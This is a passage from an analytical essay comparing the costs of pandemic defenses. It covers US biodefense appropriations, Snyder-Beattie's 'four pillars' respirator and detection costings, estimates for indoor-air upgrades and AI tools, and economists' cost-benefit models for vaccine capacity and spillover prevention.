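The Senate never passed the budget bill that was to supply the first $15 billion of the Biden administration's 2021 plan. The smaller Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced that bill in August 2022, contained no money for the plan. A month later, the National Science and Technology Council's *First Annual Report on Progress Towards Implementation of the American Pandemic Preparedness* (2022) reported progress on several of the plan's goals but stated that all five of its main parts still needed more investment.

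Congress also did not fund the $88.2 billion request of 2022, which would have provided more over five years than Sell and Watson counted over fourteen. In December 2022 it passed a law that gave the White House a permanent office for pandemic policy, but not the billions requested.

The regular budget did not make up the difference. The 2022 request would have given ASPR an average of $8 billion a year on top of its normal funding. That normal funding was $3.6 billion in fiscal 2025, and it also paid for disaster teams and hospital grants. BARDA got $950 million in 2023 and $1.015 billion in each of the next two years.

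A table from the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry lobby, compares these sums with the needs that federal agencies estimated for 2023 to 2027. The needs are labeled "multi-year", which could mean one year's share or the five-year total. One year's share is much more likely, because otherwise BioShield would already be receiving more than twice what it needs, and because the Alliance requests exactly the listed amount for the stockpile in a single year. On that reading, Congress gave BARDA, which develops new products, $1,015 million, about a ninth of the $8,851 million it needed. Congress met much more of the need for buying existing products, giving BioShield half of what it needed and the stockpile about 60 percent.

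### Budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The second Trump administration has twice proposed cutting these programs. Congress rejected the first proposal, and the House has drafted a rejection of the second.

| $ million | 2025 final | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | about 654 | 1,050 | 760 | 1,060 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 725 | 850 | 725 | 880 |
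| ASPR, all programs | 3,628 | 2,826 | 3,693 | 3,337 | about 3,650 |

The 2027 request for BARDA includes $106 million of staff costs that the administration moved to another budget line, but the 2026 request may leave such costs out. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave ASPR $867 million more than the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* summary also lists $1 billion for the stockpile.

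The 2027 request would raise funding for "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" by about $317 million, from $10 million to $327 million. But nearly all of it would run a reserve of drug ingredients, which would protect Americans more against shortages of ordinary medicines than against a new pathogen. ASPR as a whole would lose $356 million that year, including the $240 million grant program for hospital preparedness.

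In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would increase funding for countermeasures by $105 million over 2026, according to the committee's *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Bill* summary. The amounts for each program in the bill's text add up to that figure. Fleetwood quotes the text at length in an otherwise hostile article, *US-Kongress fordert 3,3 Milliarden Dollar für die Vorbereitung auf künftige Grippepandemien*. But the committee agreed to most of the hospital cut, and its bill would take $237 million from that program and cut the CDC by $1 billion overall, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*.

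The Senate committee released its version on 16 November 2026, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Fiscal 2027 had started almost seven weeks earlier, on 1 October, and neither health budget bill had been enacted. In October, Faust thought it clear that Congress would reject the administration's wider plan to cut and reorganize the health department for a second year (*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, 2026).

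Congress can appropriate money for biodefense without it being spent. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew about $500 million from BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the first two Warp Speed successes, and the projects were not restored even though Congress passed a more generous budget. Biodefense also depends on staff. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI and the New Age of Bioweapon* lists a 2026 Washington Post report that the administration's biodefense team had dwindled and its new safeguards were behind schedule, at a time of growing concern about AI-enabled pathogens.

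### Britain, companies and charities

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will receive £100 million ($134 million) in public money (Engadget, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*). Another £65 million will go to surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*).

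OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in non-cash support, which could make the lab look three times as big in headlines. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to its models and technical support. The credits probably cost the companies less than their list price, and they can't pay for a freezer, a technician or a clinical trial. This is still the largest AI-company commitment to biodefense with a public price, and credits may be as useful as cash for work that consists mostly of running models.

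Older British commitments to buildings are larger. In June 2025 Defra announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre (*Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*). The Ministry of Defence has promised £580 million over four years for its laboratory at Porton Down, according to Lab Design News' *Engineering the Vanguard*.

Private investment is far smaller than government spending. Valthos, which wants to sell threat-analysis software to governments, raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against engineered threats, raised $15 million, and Aclid, which screens DNA orders, raised $4 million. OpenAI has invested in Valthos and Red Queen Bio. The three rounds total $49 million, less than three weeks of BARDA's budget. The companies' most likely customers are the agencies whose budgets the administration keeps trying to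 cut, which makes it hard for the companies to plan.

Charities have also contributed, mostly through international bodies. In January 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million to CEPI, the vaccine fund, together about 9 percent of the $3.5 billion it was seeking for its five-year plan. Such gifts can start a neglected field or sustain a small one, but they don't replace a national budget.

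### Neglect between crises

This record supports the objection that the narrow alternative is cheap only in plans, because legislatures fund it after a disaster and lose interest before the next one. On this view, superintelligence should be compared with the biodefense that Congress will actually fund, which is much less than the plans call for.

The objection matters even in the simple model of waiting. In the invented example from the start, a full program cut the background hazard from 0.6 to 0.3 percent a year, and waiting became safer than hurrying once the hazard fell below about 0.39 percent. If protection grows in proportion to funding, Congress would have to fund at least 70 percent of the program to make waiting safer. If it funded only a third, the hazard would be 0.5 percent a year and hurrying would look safer.

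Federal support for health security has been steadier than the word "neglect" suggests. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes sixteen years in which presidents and congressional leaders of both parties built and supported these programs. Sell and Watson's yearly totals stay between $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion from 2006 to 2013, except for 2009, when a large BioShield payment came due. Congress protected BARDA again in 2026. But legislators have not expanded funding outside emergencies, so it has stayed far below the level the plans call for. This history looks more like steady underfunding than a cycle of panic and collapse, though local health departments and hospitals have experienced something closer to that cycle.

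Defenders of narrow measures also reply that the objection is about priorities. Governments may choose not to spend the money, but nobody has shown that the spending would fail if they did. A country that won't spend $10 billion a year on masks, vaccines and sensors has a weak case for accepting a large chance of catastrophe to get the same protection from superintelligence. I think most people would accept this as an answer to someone recommending a policy, but it is less convincing as an answer to someone forecasting what governments will do. If the money isn't coming, the hazard stays high during any pause, and an AI developer deciding when to launch has to take that into account.

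To prevent neglect, Coller wants a permanent Operation Warp Speed that depends as little as possible on each year's Congress. It would have the scope and budget of a national defense measure, and a statute would keep it going from one administration to the next. It would support several kinds of countermeasure technology and keep factories running continuously instead of hiring them in a crisis. Every year it would have to run a timed drill, producing a countermeasure to a hypothetical viral genome and publishing the result. The drill is the best part of the idea because it would provide the feedback that BioWatch never had.

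Coller co-founded an alliance that promotes mRNA medicines, so he has a stake in the outcome, and he gives no price. He expects AI to cut the time needed to design a countermeasure to hours within a few years. Even if he is right, trials and manufacturing would still take most of the time, which is why he emphasizes standing capacity.

BioShield is a precedent for the statute. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it to use over ten years, so that drug companies could count on a buyer. The guarantee held for the decade, though in some years Congress moved part of the fund to BARDA's research. Congress then authorized another $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but this only permitted later appropriations, and the president's first request was for $250 million. A permanent Warp Speed would need its funding written into the statute, along with limits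 on a health secretary's power to cancel the contracts.

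## Prices of individual defenses

The officials and commissioners behind those plans mostly estimated the cost of broad programs. Estimates for individual defenses, made by multiplying the price of one mask or one lamp by the number needed, range from under $1 billion to more than $400 billion.

### The four pillars and their arithmetic

The cheapest of these costings comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The Four Pillars*, an essay of October 2025, he proposes protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection that works on any pathogen, and medical countermeasures. He thinks the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. His prices are:

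- under $500 million to stockpile 30 million reusable respirators for the United States;
- perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year to work out how ordinary people could make a building pathogen-resistant;
- less than about $100 million a year for detection.

The period from October 2025 to the end of 2027 is two and a quarter years, so the yearly items would cost at most $250 million and the total would be about $750 million. That is somewhat below the headline figure, using his own prices. After 2027, the country would pay for detection every year and for new respirators every ten or twenty years, which averages roughly $125 million to $150 million a year. That is less than 2 percent of what the Apollo Program would cost.

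Respirators take up two thirds of the budget, so the total depends mostly on their price. Snyder-Beattie allots $500 million for 30 million of them, which requires a price below $17 each, including delivery and storage. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that 40 million respirators at $50 each, or $2 billion in total, would cost less than a single B-2 bomber. At $50, the 30 million would cost $1.5 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion limit before the cost of detection is added.

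He wants most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an alarm, but the $500 million covers only Americans. He expects other countries to pay about the same per head.

### What a reusable respirator costs

An elastomeric respirator is a rubbery mask that seals against the face and takes replaceable filters. The kind Snyder-Beattie recommends lets in about 1 percent of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, exposure between two wearers falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), which he thinks would stop even the most contagious respiratory disease.

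Buyers today pay more than $17 for a reusable respirator. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends a first federal purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or about $50 each, enough for fewer than 1 percent of the workers Snyder-Beattie has in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a typical price of $20 to $40. The low end probably includes older designs that don't filter exhaled air. Two people wearing those would cut the exposure only 100-fold, instead of the calculated 10,000-fold.

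Snyder-Beattie said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was "reasonably confident" of getting the price down to $10 a mask. The model he showed in the interview, which BARDA helped fund, is molded as one piece of silicone and needs no assembly. To lower the price, he would use food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone, fit one filter instead of two and order in much larger numbers. At $10 each, 30 million masks would cost $300 million, which leaves up to $200 million for storage and shipping. The plan seems feasible at that price, but a government that signed a contract now would pay more.

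Snyder-Beattie estimates that a mask lasts more than 10 years in storage in the essay and 20 years in the interview, where he adds that more tests would be good. The Federation of American Scientists memo gives 10 years for the facepiece and five for the filters. A $10 mask that lasts 20 years costs 50 cents a year, and a $50 mask that lasts 10 years costs $5 a year. The memo estimates about $3 per worker per year and proposes that employers pay it, partly from federal emergency grants.

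The number of people who need one is even less certain. Snyder-Beattie cites studies that put the workforce needed to prevent a collapse of American infrastructure at 12 million to 45 million. RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) analyzes the labor force by occupation and estimates 5.3 million to 85.7 million workers, depending on which sectors count as vital, how much exposure is acceptable and who can work from home. The table multiplies these counts by three prices.

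| Who gets a respirator | At $10 each, $ billion | At $17 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million workers (RAND, lowest) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 30 million workers (*The Four Pillars*) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| 50 million workers (Federation of American Scientists) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| 85.7 million workers (RAND, highest) | 0.86 | 1.46 | 4.29 |
| All 340 million Americans | 3.40 | 5.78 | 17.00 |

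Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that a mask for every American would be "two orders of magnitude cheaper" than missile defense, on which he said the country spends about $10 billion a year. At $10 each, the masks would cost $3.4 billion, about a third of one year's missile defense spending. Spread over 20 years, that is $170 million a year, or about a sixtieth. His comparison therefore depends on the hoped-for $10 price, the longer 20-year storage life and comparing average yearly costs. Wiblin extended the calculation to a billion essential workers worldwide, whose masks would cost $10 billion at $10 each, or $500 million a year over 20 years. At today's price of $50, they would cost $50 billion.

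In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, the standard disposable respirator, which would have lasted 50 million workers less than 11 days at one a day. A six-month supply of N95s at 50 cents to $1 each costs $90 to $180 per worker, while a reusable respirator with filters that last six months costs $10 to $50. N95s therefore cost about 2 to 18 times as much, a smaller difference than the 10 to 100 times that Wiblin suggested in the interview. Reusable respirators also take up only about 1.5 percent as much warehouse space.

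Protection costs much more if a hundredfold reduction in exposure is not enough, which Snyder-Beattie worries may be the case for mirror bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognize these hypothetical organisms, which are built from mirror-image molecules and could persist in soil and dust. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a hood or mask, give about 10,000-fold protection and cost $600 to $2,500 each, or $18 billion to $75 billion for 30 million workers. Snyder-Beattie suggests improvising instead, for instance with vacuum cleaners and air filters, but nobody can estimate the cost until engineers have tried it.

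### Detection for under $100 million a year

Respirators help only if someone notices the pathogen in time. Snyder-Beattie wants the world to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. He assumes that infections double every three days, so cases double ten times in a month and grow about 1,000-fold. To give a month's warning before everyone is infected, detectors must pick up the pathogen by the time 0.1 percent of people, or eight million worldwide, have had it.

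The price depends on this threshold because laboratories have to read more genetic material to find a rarer pathogen. If "most" means half the population, laboratories need to catch the pathogen at 0.05 percent, which would take about twice the sequencing. If infections double every five days, a month allows only six doublings, and a threshold of about 1.5 percent is enough. Snyder-Beattie's assumption is therefore demanding, and a cheaper network would still work against slower outbreaks.

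His figure looks low compared with what governments have paid. The federal wastewater system averaged $125 million a year while covering less than half the population, and BioWatch cost up to $115 million, though neither screens for unfamiliar germs. The early-warning budget in the 2021 White House plan is $310 million to $440 million a year. But a network meant only to detect a germ spreading worldwide can leave out most towns, since a pathogen that has reached one person in a thousand will be present in nearly every large city. A health department that wants to find an outbreak early enough to contain it needs many more sites and can expect to pay several times as much.

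### DNA screening and the unpriced pillar

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and the software may cost them nothing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Interventions*, the nonprofit SecureDNA offers free screening to manufacturers, and the Swiss foundation IBBIS develops free open-source tools. The remaining cost is staff time to review flagged orders, identify the customers, keep the list current, and test whether companies catch the orders they should. Firms and charities bear these costs, which hardly appear in public budgets. Snyder-Beattie's $1 billion also excludes screening, because he counts it as prevention, which he calls plan A and which takes up most of his current spending.

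The case for stopping orders at the source rests partly on how cheap an attack could be. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that after 2001 the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, while researchers synthesized horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. At those prices, defense costs 10,000 times as much as attack, or 1,000 times as much if evading safeguards and hiring experts made the attack ten times as expensive.

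Respirators do not improve this ratio much, since $500 million against $100,000 is still 5,000 to 1. Their advantage is that the defender buys them only once. If an attacker could choose among 50 viruses, a defender relying on vaccines would need 50 vaccines, costing perhaps $50 billion at the smallpox price, while the respirators would still cost $500 million.

Snyder-Beattie gives no price for the fourth pillar, medical countermeasures. He calls it an open question whether they could work against every possible future weapon, though his hunch is that in theory they should. In the interview he describes the whole plan as a way to buy time, and says countermeasures would eventually get the world out of a bad scenario. The $1 billion therefore covers buying time but not the countermeasures themselves. The White House plan included $41 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests, mainly for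 the United States, which is more than 50 times the cost of his other three pillars. Much of that money was for factory capacity and trials, which are expensive no matter who designs the drug.

### Instructions for a building or equipment for every building

Published prices differ most for indoor air. For $5 million to $10 million a year, Snyder-Beattie would develop a guidebook or chatbot good enough that a randomly chosen group of people could convert a building within two weeks, using materials already at hand or in a stockpile. The converted building should cut pathogens from outdoors by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He mentions turning household insulation into fine air filters, using furnace fans to keep air flowing outward, and making a disinfectant from salt water and electricity. The money would pay for research and testing, and households would supply the equipment. If 130 million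 American households each spent $100 on tape, fans and filters, the total would be $13 billion, spent during an emergency when everyone wanted the same goods.

Snyder-Beattie also proposes filling rooms with invisible triethylene glycol vapor, which damages pathogens and seems safe to breathe. Natural gas processors already use so much of the chemical that American production could cover all the country's industrial floor space and part of its housing. The cost of this defense is therefore mostly the cost of planning how to redirect the supply. Experiments in the 1940s found reductions of up to 10,000-fold, but in the interview Snyder-Beattie expects only about 30-fold in real rooms because air keeps moving in and out, so the vapor would not meet the guidebook's target by itself.

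Two nonprofits, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, estimate that upgrading the air in all public buildings in the United States would cost $120 billion to $420 billion, or about $350 to $1,240 per American. They estimate that ideal use of ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in those buildings would cut the transmission of respiratory illness across the population by 30 to 75 percent. Spread over ten years, the upgrade would cost $12 billion to $42 billion a year, compared with $17.6 billion a year for the largest official American biodefense plan. Building owners might pay most of the cost of the upgrade.

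The range is wide partly because nobody has settled the unit price. Engineers measure air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. One unit does as much good as replacing all the air in a room once an hour. One unpublished estimate puts the price of a unit at about $136 for ventilation and $14 for ultraviolet light. In *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped*, a forum discussion, a critic objects that such a figure means little without the size of the room. A commenter on the 1Day Sooner report used a rough model to estimate about $100 a year for ultraviolet light, seven times the report's $14. If correct, that estimate would remove most of ultraviolet light's price advantage over ventilation. The lower price assumes very high cleaning rates, which come mostly from computer models and from tests on coronaviruses and tuberculosis. Viruses such as polio need four to five times the ultraviolet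 dose that coronaviruses do.

Safety also affects the price. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so they have to go in ducts or behind shields near the ceiling. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that is probably safe for people in the room, and they would be simpler to install, but 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities consider current models too expensive for wide use. They think $5 million could fund the development of a solid-state light source. If a few million dollars of research halved the cost of lamps, it would be worth more than any discount a government could negotiate later.

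The same critic also doubts the benefit, guessing that "public buildings", narrowly defined, account for less than 10 percent of American transmission. Halving transmission is possible only if the term includes offices, shops and schools, so a reader needs to know which buildings the estimate covers before using it to judge cost-effectiveness.

### Why the totals differ so much

A stockpile of 30 million respirators for critical workers directly protects fewer than one in ten Americans, and only in an emergency, while everybody else stays home. Clean air in every public building protects anyone who enters, on ordinary days as well. Masks for the whole population cost about eleven times as much as masks for critical workers alone. Upgrading the buildings costs at least seven times as much as masks for the whole population, even at $50 per mask.

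Supporters of permanent installation think the extra money buys reliability. In the forum post *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a former far-UVC researcher argues that people are lazy and make mistakes with masks, while lamps and filters work without anyone's cooperation. Widespread far-UVC could in theory end an outbreak that nobody ever noticed. The writer acknowledges that having worked on the technology may bias their view.

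Snyder-Beattie responds that motivation depends on the danger. In his view, COVID-19 killed many people but was too mild to make everyone take drastic measures, and people would wear masks properly if infection meant near-certain death. That is plausible for the worst pandemics, but much less so for moderate ones or for a pathogen whose symptoms appear late. A government worried mainly about extinction could reasonably buy only the stockpile, but one that also wants fewer deaths from influenza has a reason to pay for protections in buildings and can attribute part of their cost to that benefit.

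### Specialized AI tools and the general models behind them

The expensive physical items, such as masks, filters and lamps that kill microbes, don't need advanced AI. They account for about two thirds of the cost of Snyder-Beattie's first three pillars and all of the hundreds of billions for public buildings.

AI is more useful for handling information. It can help sort the genetic material in a wastewater sample and recognize dangerous sequences that someone has altered to look harmless, and a chatbot could explain to a family how to seal a bedroom. AI may help most with developing drugs and vaccines, because models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Evo 2, which was trained on the DNA of many kinds of organisms, can shorten the search for them.

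Biological models like Evo 2 are cheap to train compared with general ones. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, reported training Evo 2 on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for several months. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, using 2,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $11 million. That excludes salaries, failed runs and above all the data, which biologists gathered over decades at public expense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, a model now several generations old, had cost more than $100 million.

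Programs built around such models cost more than training the models, judging by Red Queen Bio's $15 million and the £100 million for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Both sums are small next to the $24.2 billion that the White House wanted for vaccines, because a better design does little to reduce the cost of trials and factories.

The objection to calling these defenses narrow is that the best tools increasingly come from general models. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models can outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and link the claim to SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model, before its release. The British lab will also use general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A supporter of rapid AI development can argue that the cheap defenses are a by-product of the frontier spending they are supposed to replace, and that a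 fair price would include some of that spending.

This is a good point about accounting but a weaker one about policy, because the general models already exist and a defender pays only for using them. None of the prices above assumes a system more capable than today's. If developers stopped training stronger general models, detection and screening would keep their current tools, and attackers could no longer expect better help from new general models. Specialized models could keep improving for both sides. The dependence on general models becomes serious for countermeasures against unfamiliar threats, the pillar with no price, where a stronger model might find a treatment that today's tools would miss.

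If general models keep improving, the prices of attack and defense will diverge. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders because physical infrastructure does not get cheaper the way computing does. Silicone and ductwork will cost about the same in five years, while advice on laboratory work may cost almost nothing. Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about the informational half of the problem. He reasons that recognizing a dangerous sequence should be easier than inventing one, so an AI that can disguise a pathogen should also be able to spot the disguise, provided defenders dedicate resources to it. The AI-redesigned proteins that most screening programs missed in 2025 show why that condition matters, since defenders don't benefit from the advantage until someone pays to update the software.

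## Cost-benefit models of pandemic preparation

Whether a defense is worth its price depends on how often pandemics come, how much damage they do and how much of that damage the defense would avert. Economists have made this calculation most fully for vaccine factories, and a group of ecologists and public health researchers has attempted it for keeping animal viruses out of people. Both concluded that preparation would repay its cost many times over. They relied on records of past epidemics, which are a poor guide to designed pathogens.

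### How often pandemics come

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) bases its estimates of pandemic frequency on 476 epidemics since 1600 that Marco Marani and colleagues catalogued. Historians have usable figures for the duration and deaths of 271 of them. The paper measures an epidemic's intensity in deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The intensity of COVID-19 is about 0.32, while that of the 1918 flu is 5.7 if it killed 32 million people and 17.8 if it killed 100 million.

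Large pandemics are too rare for 20 years of data to show how often to expect one. Four centuries of data are enough, but they include the time before antibiotics. Marani's method uses the long record to estimate the proportion of small epidemics to large ones, which has stayed fairly stable, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size occur. Seven of those 20 years had an epidemic big enough to leave a record.

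The sizes fit a heavy-tailed curve, on which extreme events are rare but common enough to cause much of the total harm. With the published values, the chance that an epidemic of intensity *i* or worse strikes in a given year is

0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

Here 0.35 is seven years out of 20, and 0.38 is the share of epidemics that the curve places above the smallest recorded size. The annual probability of a pandemic of COVID-19's intensity is a little under 1 percent, or one every 105 years. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (Bell, von Agris and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure of 129 years from Marani's corrected results. It also cites 292 or 877 years for a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, depending on whether the risk is rising.

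### From deaths to dollars

The economists add up three kinds of loss. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide estimate based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The same study put the American figure at $7.2 million.

The estimate of lost output comes from a line fitted through five epidemics (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19). It gives a yearly loss of 2.09 × *i*^0.46 percent of world GDP, where *i* measures how deadly the pandemic is, so a pandemic ten times as deadly costs about three times as much output. Five points are very few for such a fit, and the points for SARS and Zika use a nominal 1,000 deaths. The line also fits the two big pandemics poorly. It gives a loss of 1.2 percent of GDP a year for COVID-19, when the actual loss was 3.6 percent, and more than 4 percent for the 1918 flu, when the recorded loss was 2 percent.

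The third loss comes from school closures, which lower children's future earnings. The economists assume this loss is always 72 percent as large as the loss of output, the ratio they found for COVID-19.

The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost $13.8 trillion in output by 2024, and the World Bank put the lost future earnings of schoolchildren at $10 trillion to $17 trillion. Glennerster and colleagues give two figures for excess deaths, 7 million to 13 million and 21.3 million. At $1.3 million per death, these deaths represent a loss of between $9 trillion and $28 trillion. The lowest estimates for the three kinds of loss add up to about $33 trillion.

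Averaged over all the pandemics the curve predicts, the expected loss is about $427 billion in the first year, including some 240,000 deaths, and it grows by 1.6 percent a year with incomes. Discounted at 4 percent a year, all future losses have a present value of $17.8 trillion, equivalent to a constant loss of $712 billion a year. Deaths make up 73 percent of that loss, lost output 16 percent and lost schooling 11 percent.

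The economists also varied their assumptions one at a time, and the estimated yearly loss ranged from $356 billion to $2.1 trillion. The low figure comes from halving the chance of a pandemic. The high figure comes from lowering the discount rate to 2 percent while keeping the pandemic assumptions the same, so it isn't a more pessimistic forecast of disease.

### What spare vaccine factories would be worth

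The program under evaluation would let the world make enough vaccine for 70 percent of its people within six months of a new virus appearing. Reaching that level took roughly two years for COVID-19, and most of the delay came from scaling up production after approval.

The comparison assumes a fairly competent status quo, in which governments wait for the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19 and then build factories before trials finish, as Operation Warp Speed did. Shortages of materials and equipment limit production to 4.5 billion vaccine courses a year.

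Under the program, governments build capacity for another 24 billion courses a year before a pandemic. That is three for every person in the world, because much of the capacity will suit the wrong vaccine. The economists assume that 30 percent of it can start producing a successful vaccine as soon as the vaccine is approved. Another 40 percent can switch over after two months for mRNA vaccines or six months for other kinds, and the rest is useless in that pandemic. They also assume a 20 percent chance that no vaccine works at all.

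The up-front total of $60 billion is easy to check, unlike the White House's totals. A third of the capacity is for mRNA vaccines and costs $12 billion, at $1.50 per course of annual capacity. The rest costs $48 billion, at $3 per course. Replacing the 8 percent of capacity that wears out each year costs about $5 billion. Between pandemics, drug companies would rent the production lines to make ordinary vaccines and cover 70 percent of the cost.

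| Present value, $ billion | With advance factories | Status quo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, net of rent | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Benefit in the next serious pandemic | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The extra benefit comes from finishing the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner and is some 15 times the extra cost. The conclusion would therefore hold even with large errors in the estimates, which matters because many of the cost figures come from news reports and interviews with people in the industry. The smallest gain in any of the tests was $288 billion, when vaccines could prevent only 30 percent of the harm instead of half. Waiting became the better policy only under extreme assumptions, such as pandemics being 20 times rarer than in the main estimate or vaccines preventing only 3 percent of the harm. The program was still better than waiting when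 every death was valued at zero.

A government that could afford only part of the program would still get most of the benefit. Half the program's capacity would cost $30 billion and gain $303 billion, while nearly double the capacity would cost $113 billion and gain $705 billion.

The program would still not end pandemics. Its $785 billion benefit is less than a tenth of the $8.4 trillion the economists expect the next serious pandemic to cost. Part of the gap comes from their assumptions that treatments would prevent some of the harm anyway and that some people would refuse the vaccine. Much of the rest is harm that happens before the doses arrive, which masks, clean air and early detection could reduce. The model doesn't cover these measures, though the economists expect other preparations to be worth their cost as well.

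### Why countries wait for each other

Drug companies won't build spare vaccine factories on their own, because political pressure keeps prices low in a pandemic and they can't expect to recover the cost of a factory kept ready for decades. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while by one estimate the capacity to make one course per year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021.

Governments have a milder form of the same problem. A country that enters a pandemic with its own factories doesn't have to bid for scarce materials, which leaves more for other countries at lower prices. Once it has vaccinated its own people, its factories can also supply those countries. They get both benefits without paying for the factories, so each government is tempted to let another one build, and too few get built.

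The temptation to rely on other countries' preparations has a limit, because if nobody builds in advance, all governments compete for the same supplies in the crisis, and a country with its own factories avoids that competition. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 per person. The American figure probably understates the gain as Americans would value it, because it values deaths at the world average. A treaty could do better, but rich countries might drop out if countries paid according to income and received vaccine according to population. They would be more likely to stay if they knew that the agreement would collapse without them.

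If the United States would profit even from building alone, as this result suggests, free-riding can't explain why Congress funded neither the 2021 nor the 2022 plan. Neglect between crises is a better explanation.

### Stopping viruses at the source

Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, object to plans that act only after people fall ill. They would rather prevent spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to people. Their yearly cost estimates are:

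- $19 billion to close China's wildlife farms;
- $1.5 billion to $9.6 billion to halve deforestation;
- about $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion to make livestock farming safer;
- $250 million to $750 million to monitor the wildlife trade;
- $217 million to $279 million to detect and contain early outbreaks;
- $120 million to $340 million to catalogue unknown viruses.

The items add up to $22 billion to $31 billion, although the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health puts the total at about $20 billion a year. Most of the money is for the Chinese farms, without which the program would cost between $2.6 billion and $12 billion. China has already banned most eating of wild land animals, but not the trade in them for fur or medicine.

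To estimate the losses from pandemics, the team listed every new animal-borne virus since 1918 that killed at least ten people and fitted its own heavy-tailed curve to the data. At today's population, this gives 3.3 million expected deaths a year. Because they can't know which countries the next pandemic will hit, they value a life at $107,000 to $6.4 million, which puts the value of the lives lost at $350 billion to $21 trillion a year. They add $212 billion in lost income.

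Their estimate of deaths is about 14 times the one implied by the vaccine model, mainly because their list of outbreaks starts in 1918, with the worst pandemic of the century. Without the 1918 flu, the team's estimate drops to 400,000 deaths, much closer to the economists' 240,000. Bell and colleagues add that most victims of the 1918 flu probably died of secondary bacterial infections, which doctors can now treat. The income figure is also too high. The team assumes that an average outbreak costs 0.6 percent of world income, but its list includes Zika, which killed 50 people, and the economists put the whole cost of SARS at 0.1 percent.

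The team estimates what halving the frequency of outbreaks would be worth but gives no evidence that its program would prevent that much spillover. At the low end of the team's valuation, with lost income included, the program would have to avert only 4 to 6 percent of the losses to pay for itself. With the 1918 flu and lost income both excluded, it would have to avert more than half. Bell and colleagues also question the biology. They argue that better tests explain much of the apparent rise in outbreaks, that clearing forest sometimes reduces disease, and that if COVID-19 came from a laboratory, wildlife controls would not have stopped it. Some of their claims go beyond the evidence, but their point about deforestation is a serious objection to the second-largest item on the list.

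*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* gives a lower estimate for prevention, $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year, and reports a 3:1 cost advantage over managing pandemics, at $30.1 billion. The ratio means little because it doesn't account for what each sum would achieve. Bell and colleagues note that international agencies are asking for both sums.

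The case for vaccine factories is stronger than the case for spillover control. Early detection and safer farms cost so little, however, that they would be worth funding even if they prevented very little harm.

### The cap at 1918

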